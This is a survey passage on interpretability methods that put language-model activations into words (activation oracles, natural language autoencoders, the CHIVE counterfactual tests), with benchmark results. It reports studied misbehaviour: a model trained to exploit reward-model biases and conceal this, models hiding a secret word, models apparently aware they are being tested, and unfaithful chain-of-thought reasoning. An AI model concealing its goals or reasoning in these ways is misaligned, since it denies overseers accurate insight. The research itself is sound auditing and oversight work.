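The table shows how well different explainers described the features of Llama 3.1 8B. The first column gives a language model's rating (out of 100) of how similar each new description was to the existing label. The second gives the simulator score (multiplied by 100) for descriptions of whole activations, which the explainers had not trained on.

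| Explainer | Features, rated by a judge | Whole activations, simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

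Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access, since the target explained its own activations better than Qwen or a much larger Llama did. But its two close relatives got equally good ratings, so the explainer doesn't have to be the same model. It seems to need activations that represent things in a similar way. The result for the 70-billion-parameter model supports this reading. Its activation vectors have more dimensions than the target's, so the researchers added a matrix $\Pi$ to convert the target's vectors. The rating rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when they first trained this matrix to match the larger model's own activations for the same text, by minimizing $\|h^{\text{explainer}} - \Pi\, h^{\text{target}}\|$. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, its instruction-tuned relative scored 57.1, compared with 43.5 for Gemma itself.

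Similar activations also reduce the number of labels needed for training. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

The gap was larger on the other two types of question. Qwen3-8B predicted exactly how deleting a hint would affect its answer in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same labels and 8.9% for Qwen without training. For activation patching, the figures were 64.0%, 54.1% and 5.0%. Because these comparisons include no other model closely related to Qwen, they can't show whether Qwen's advantage comes from self-knowledge or from the similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained. Guo and colleagues' comparison with a second copy of the same model, described in the previous section, is better evidence on the hint questions.

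An explainer trained this way also inherits the errors of the methods that produced its labels. Li and colleagues looked through 100 descriptions that the judge had rated 0 and attributed only about 27 of them to mistakes by the explainer. The most common cause of a 0 rating was a vague or wrong label. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "rather than", but its official label mentions technical terms about computation. The trained explainer described the feature as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts, which is correct, but the judge rated it 0.

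### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about an activation. The prompt contains placeholder symbols followed by a question, such as whether the text is positive. At an early layer, the researchers add an activation $v_i$ from the target model to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

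$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there. Training used about a million examples of three tasks whose answers come from known text. The oracle had to answer questions about the target's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, and predict the words before or after the point where the researchers took the activations.

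The main tests measured whether the oracle could report information that was in the target model but not in its prompt. In one, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the prompt contained only a name. Oracles for three open-weight models correctly named details such as the person's favorite food or sport about 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 35% of the time. The open-weight models themselves got over 80% right when asked directly.

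These tests matter because an oracle may only be recovering what was in the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier benchmarks, with questions such as which currency a country uses. A version of Llama trained to read activations averaged 64%, but so did an ordinary Llama that read the prompt. Prompts that another model rebuilt from the activations were enough to answer most types of question about equally well. When the model reading the activations knew facts that the target didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge, so its answer didn't show what the target knew. The secret-word test avoids both problems because the word is not in the prompt and the oracle was trained only on the original model, which had no secret.

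At a success rate of 21%, most answers are still wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often guesses when it has little information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented details and vague answers among the problems that make oracles hard to use. The question can make this worse by suggesting an answer. If we ask whether the model represents the user as Russian, "yes" is an easy guess. We would also have to suspect this already to think of asking about it.

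### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed both the question and the need for labels. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to recover it from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is English text. The system has two parts, both made from copies of the target model:

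1. The verbalizer takes an activation $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a text $z$ of four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced $h$, reads $z$ and outputs a vector $R(z)$.

Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right],$$

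and the researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar h\|^2\right]},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on example summaries. To make these, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages cut off at a random point and asked it to list what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Opus 4.5 had only the text to work from, so its summaries are guesses about the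 other model.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, which used no further summaries. The verbalizer wrote texts for new activations and received the reward $-\|h - R(z)\|^2$, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing, while the reconstructor trained on the same texts. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The texts also became more useful for guessing facts about the input and the model's behavior, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 on one set of classification questions.

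The rabbit example comes from this study. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. To test this, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the text. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at that point:

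$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z), \qquad h \to h + \alpha \|h\| \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

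This edit might have worked only by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided that problem. The instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text and added the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edited text named no number, so the edit must have done something other than make a particular number more likely by naming it. However, the original behavior was fragile and could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

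### Can text recover an activation without being true?

The reconstructor can recover an activation from a text that describes it incorrectly, because the loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without Claude's summaries, the verbalizer ended up writing garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the two parts had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the texts' ordinary meaning.

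They also found that the texts often contained false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details, according to figures cited in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026). The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout reinforcement learning.

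Deleting a true claim from a text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which suggests that training favors true claims. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructor therefore responds to how close a claim is to the activation, and that true claims help more only because they tend to be closest. In their example, a text contains the claims that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. The second could then be false without worsening the reconstruction, as long as its wording pointed in roughly the same direction.

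Zhang and Turner tested this by starting one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with false summaries. They told Claude to write statements related to the passage but entirely wrong. After reinforcement learning, they had another Claude model check the verbalizer's claims against the passage.

| Claude's summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
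| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders recovered the activations almost equally well, although one produced text that contained almost no true claims. A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) is therefore poor evidence that the text is correct. Even with ordinary summaries, reinforcement learning made the claims less accurate.

Part of this result has a less alarming explanation. Claude's false summaries still tended to quote the last words of the passage correctly, and these words matter a lot for the activation at that point. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may therefore account for most of the reconstruction, but the FVE doesn't show which ones. Training did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added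 a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found the same problem in other models. They examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in the generated texts were contradicted or unsupported by the passage. When a passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, a verbalizer produced three different wrong names. The texts were still informative, because a language model that saw only the text could pick the true continuation of the passage from ten options at least 96% of the time.

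Lek and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders for three models and found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found no such increase in false claims for the Claude models, perhaps because the models and judges differed. "Unsupported" is also a broad category. At the end of the couplet's first line, the text does not yet support a claim that the poem is about a rabbit, but the claim may accurately describe what the model is planning.

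Part of the trouble may lie in the loss, which can fail to reward useful information. For activations of length 1, the best possible reconstruction from a text $z$ has an expected error of

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that the text could describe. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The text "horizontal" rules out two of these directions, but left and right average to zero, so the error is 2, the same as with no text at all. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards the verbalizer for text that helps to remove the noise. Now "horizontal" is useful, because it rules out the vertical directions that the noisy copy leaves open. With this method, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was 61% instead of 78% for Gemma 3 12B, and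 72% instead of 84% for Qwen2.5-7B, while the texts remained about as informative. Most claims still had no support in the passage.

### Using the texts in an audit

A claim about what the model was thinking is harder to check than a claim about the input, which readers can compare with the input itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which amounted to two sessions, both about designing tests. On 10 of 16 real evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and on seven of these ten the model never voiced a suspicion. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, and pushing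 the activations towards or away from awareness of a test moved the rate in the expected direction.

These results show that the texts reflect some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that the activations might encode only that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark, which would produce the same results without any belief about being tested. The method can also miss awareness that the model expresses. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model stated its suspicion of being tested more often than the texts revealed it, partly because 50 points cover little of a long response.

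The researchers also used the method in an audit whose answer they already knew. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. It then learned to exploit many of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of the model's behavior. The agent could succeed without seeing any training data when it had the autoencoder's texts and could talk to the model. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found texts that described this as a known bias of reward models.

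This is good evidence that the texts can lead an auditor to the right hypothesis, but the setup helped in two ways. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned from the invented documents and may have drawn on them as well as on the activation. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for these biases. Texts from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to use. The texts didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases, and agents that could search the invented documents did well without the texts.

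Comparing a model's activations before and after training may show an auditor more directly what changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between the activations of a model trained to keep a word secret and those of the original model. The resulting texts revealed the word for most of the models tested.

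Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across several words of the input, treating them as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Describing each activation takes around 500 words or word fragments, which is one reason to be selective. Šekrst and Geld reply that the advice works where people need it least, because nobody has an independent record of a deployed model's hidden goals. Their objection is too strong as a general rule. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations suggested that it took the users for native Russian speakers. The researchers then searched the training data and found English translations of foreign prompts paired with answers still in the original language. They could check this explanation because the flaw was in the training data, though there may be no such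 record of a suspicion that never appears in the model's output.

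## Explaining behavior found in ordinary use

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew what an explanation ought to mention because they had planted a cue, a secret word or a bias. But when a model does something odd in ordinary use, usually nobody knows why.

### Contradictions without a planted cue

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompt. They asked models reversed pairs of questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. The correct answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, in one of them correctly arguing that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to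 the second question in 126 of 200 attempts, in one of them arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers gave 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, with ten responses per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points and the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points on questions of that kind. The model also had to be less accurate on the question whose right answer went against that leaning. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

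A contradiction can also arise because the two wordings lead the model to recall different facts. In about half of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed, such as the release date given for the same film. In another 18%, the model kept the facts but changed its argument, which is better evidence that it leaned towards an answer and then found reasons for it. The best models' tiny rates of unfaithful pairs suggest that this test will soon detect very little, as Mayne and colleagues warned.

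Arcuschin and colleagues found a different failure in competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n \geq 2$. Its answer, $n = 1$, is correct, but its reasoning contains no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model identified the step as invalid.

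### Starting from odd behavior

Reversed questions can reveal only one kind of failure. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, developed a more general method called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study responds 30 times to each prompt. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
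2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behavior in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** An agent built on Opus edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to test possible causes. The model under study responds 30 more times to each edited prompt, and another model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
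4. **Verify.** A judge, also a language model, reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

In one investigation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contains a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including `max`, then adds `min`. So `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake. The table shows the effects of this and other edits.

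| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename only `max` | 17% |
| Rename only `min` | 7% |
| Rename the parameters `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment on what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that the two names together lead Gemma to assume the function returns a number between a minimum and a maximum, even when Gemma has traced the arithmetic correctly.

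The method also works on models that reason before answering. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first in the list, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the agent moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, so its position mattered far more than the chain of thought suggested.

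### Claims that an experiment can settle

Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the agent's written explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. For example, according to the `randomNum` report, Gemma gives the correct range 97% of the time when the parameters are `a` and `b`. But a response that doesn't mention the range also gets a "no" on the yes-or-no question, so the true figure may be lower. The agent also rejects the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs to seem helpful, although asking for bugs halved the error rate.

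The researchers therefore test only claims about individual edits. Each claim is that an edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. If $r$ is the measured rate before the edit and $r'$ the rate after it, the label is

$$\begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } |r' - r| \geq 0.50 \\ \text{false} & \text{if } |r' - r| \leq 0.15 \\ \text{left out} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

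Renaming the parameters `a` and `b` shifted the error rate by 83 points, so a claim that this edit matters counts as true. Adding the comment shifted it by 13 points, so the same claim about that edit would count as false. Asking for bugs would give neither a true claim nor a false one. The gap between the thresholds for true and false claims matters because a rate measured on 30 responses can easily be off by 10 points or more. The false claims are also plausible, since the agent considered each of those edits worth testing.

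For the main evaluation, the researchers kept only claims with a concrete cause, a repeatable effect and a single change to the prompt. This left 1,294 of Gemma's 4,433 claims. The main findings were the same without these filters.

### No gain from reading activations

Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. In some runs, Claude could also make up to five queries to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers repeated the test with two other models making the predictions. The table shows AUROC scores, where random guessing gives 0.5.

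| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Results were similar when the predictor could make more queries and when Qwen3-8B was the model under study. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, and three had worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

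The tools usually described both the feature that an edit would change and the behavior in question, but the predictor already had both in the conversation. It needed the causal link between them, which the autoencoder's texts stated explicitly for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). The texts gave weaker hints for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and adding these hints to the predictions made almost no difference.

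One case from an earlier run shows how the tools could help. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's texts contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered the probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25.

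In the other case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's texts mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Better autoencoders may not solve this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B access to activations from several layers and from earlier words, and rewarded it for true claims. It did better on most of their tests, but no better at showing whether a misleading hint had changed Qwen's answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues leave open the possibility that the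 information is there and current tools fail to put it into words.

### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

The same investigations can supply training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit, and trained the model to answer yes or no to a claim about the edit. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from investigations it had carried out on itself. The larger model's improvement therefore can't come from imitating a stronger investigator.

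Both models improved substantially on new conversations from WildChat and on conversations from PETRI, a program that tests models in risky scenarios. On both, they came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. They also improved on two tests with planted cues, which the training had not targeted. One test added the user's opinion to a Reddit post about a personal dispute, and the other added cues to MMLU exam questions. The table shows how often each model predicted that its answer would change without the cue.

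| Model | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | MMLU cue mattered | MMLU cue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |

The smaller model learned to tell the cases apart, especially for opinions. The larger model still missed 89% of the opinions that had changed its answer. It had learned to rank the cases, so its AUROC was better than this miss rate suggests, but it still rarely output "yes".

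The variety of the training data probably helps. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to end each answer by naming any supplied information that the answer depended on. Some of the improvement carried over to new kinds of information when the training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and other models' answers, but accuracy on the other kinds fell when it covered only user suggestions. CHIVE provides much more variety, since its behaviors and causes come from thousands of conversations.

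Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write full explanations, which would be more useful because an explanation can name a cause nobody has thought of. The results were mixed. Qwen3.5-397B became better at citing the cue as the reason for its answer only when the cue had mattered, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%. Qwen3-8B learned to cite the user's opinion almost indiscriminately, in 84% of cases where it had mattered and 82% where it hadn't.

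On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak simulators predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. This test may miss some of what the models learned, since an explanation can be right about the main cause without covering the edit being tested. When the researchers looked only at behaviors with one clear trigger, all the trained models named the trigger more often than before training. The researchers consider this result preliminary because the same process produced both the training data and the test.

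### Conflicting evidence on privileged access

To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, then on the same claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the effects of edits as well as the model the claims described. By contrast, Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for Qwen over Llama on hints. Guo and colleagues report a different form of privileged access, in which a trained model's explanations fit its current behavior better than the original behavior described by its training labels. The effect may depend on the setup. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that, with such varied behavior, both models may still have been learning Qwen's general habits, and that any advantage from self-knowledge would appear only with more data.

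*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives evidence to the contrary. It adds an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B, in which the model uses the same parameters to answer questions about its own behavior. On tests such as detecting lies and flattery, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, while two larger outside models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647. GLM-5.3, which had no such training, scored 0.828 from the conversation alone. The observer's lead over the two trained models is therefore weaker evidence of privileged access than it appears, and its smaller lead over GLM-5.3 is a better guide to how much the observer adds.

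### Why other studies found more

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped simulators predict the behavior of all 18 models tested. With CHIVE's claims, explanations from the untrained Qwen models helped none of the five simulators. Simulator strength can't fully explain this difference. Strong simulators have less to gain from explanations, but the five included the fairly weak Gemma 3 12B.

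The tasks probably matter more. Mayne and colleagues mostly used short records with a fixed set of features, so an explanation that included the important ones often covered whatever changed next. In a long conversation, an edit can change something the explanation left out. CHIVE also selects behavior that Opus finds surprising, so the obvious reason is more likely to be wrong. For example, a model that explained its choice of *Phineas and Ferb* by the show's popularity would mislead anyone predicting its choice from a changed list.

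The activation tools had done well on models that researchers had trained to keep a secret or pursue a hidden goal. In those models, a concept that appears in the activations but not in the prompt is a strong clue. Gemma's mistake was a natural behavior, and its cause was in the prompt, in the names `max` and `min`. The difficulty was working out which of the many visible details mattered.

The test also allowed the tools only to read activations, not change them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed an activation and watched the poem change, which confirmed that Claude was planning a rhyme. In CHIVE's test, changing activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess, so the restriction is fair. But some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit, so the best possible score is unknown.

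People often recommend these tools for suggesting causes for investigators to check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four examples from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study, including the English prompts that received Russian answers. They described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without the tool's findings and asked for five possible causes. In at least 60% of attempts, each model's first three guesses included the cause the tool had found. For known behaviors like these, it is harder to decide which guess is right, and CHIVE tests this step.

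### A proxy for cases nobody can check

Predicting the effect of an edit has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy. Developers most need these tools when they have no other way to check the answer, for example when a model behaves well and they want to know whether it did so only because it suspected it was being tested. Nobody can measure how often the tools answer such questions correctly, because the correct answers are unknown. The closest substitute is to ask the same kind of question, why a model did something unusual, in cases where an experiment can settle it.

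The substitute is imperfect because CHIVE mostly finds simple oddities such as coding mistakes, while the strategies that worry developers may be easier to see in activations. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about the work, one of the researchers calls the test fair and the result a reason to trust the tools less. But the researcher adds that the tools are most likely to help where experiments on the prompt are hardest. For instance, it is difficult to build a convincing test in which a model could kill someone.

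System cards also tend to describe what a model believed, for example that a way around its permissions was legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it believed otherwise, which is again a claim about what it would have done in a different situation. They conclude that such causal claims should count only as suggestive evidence when they rest on these tools, and they recommend that developers report separately what a reader could have learned from the conversation alone.
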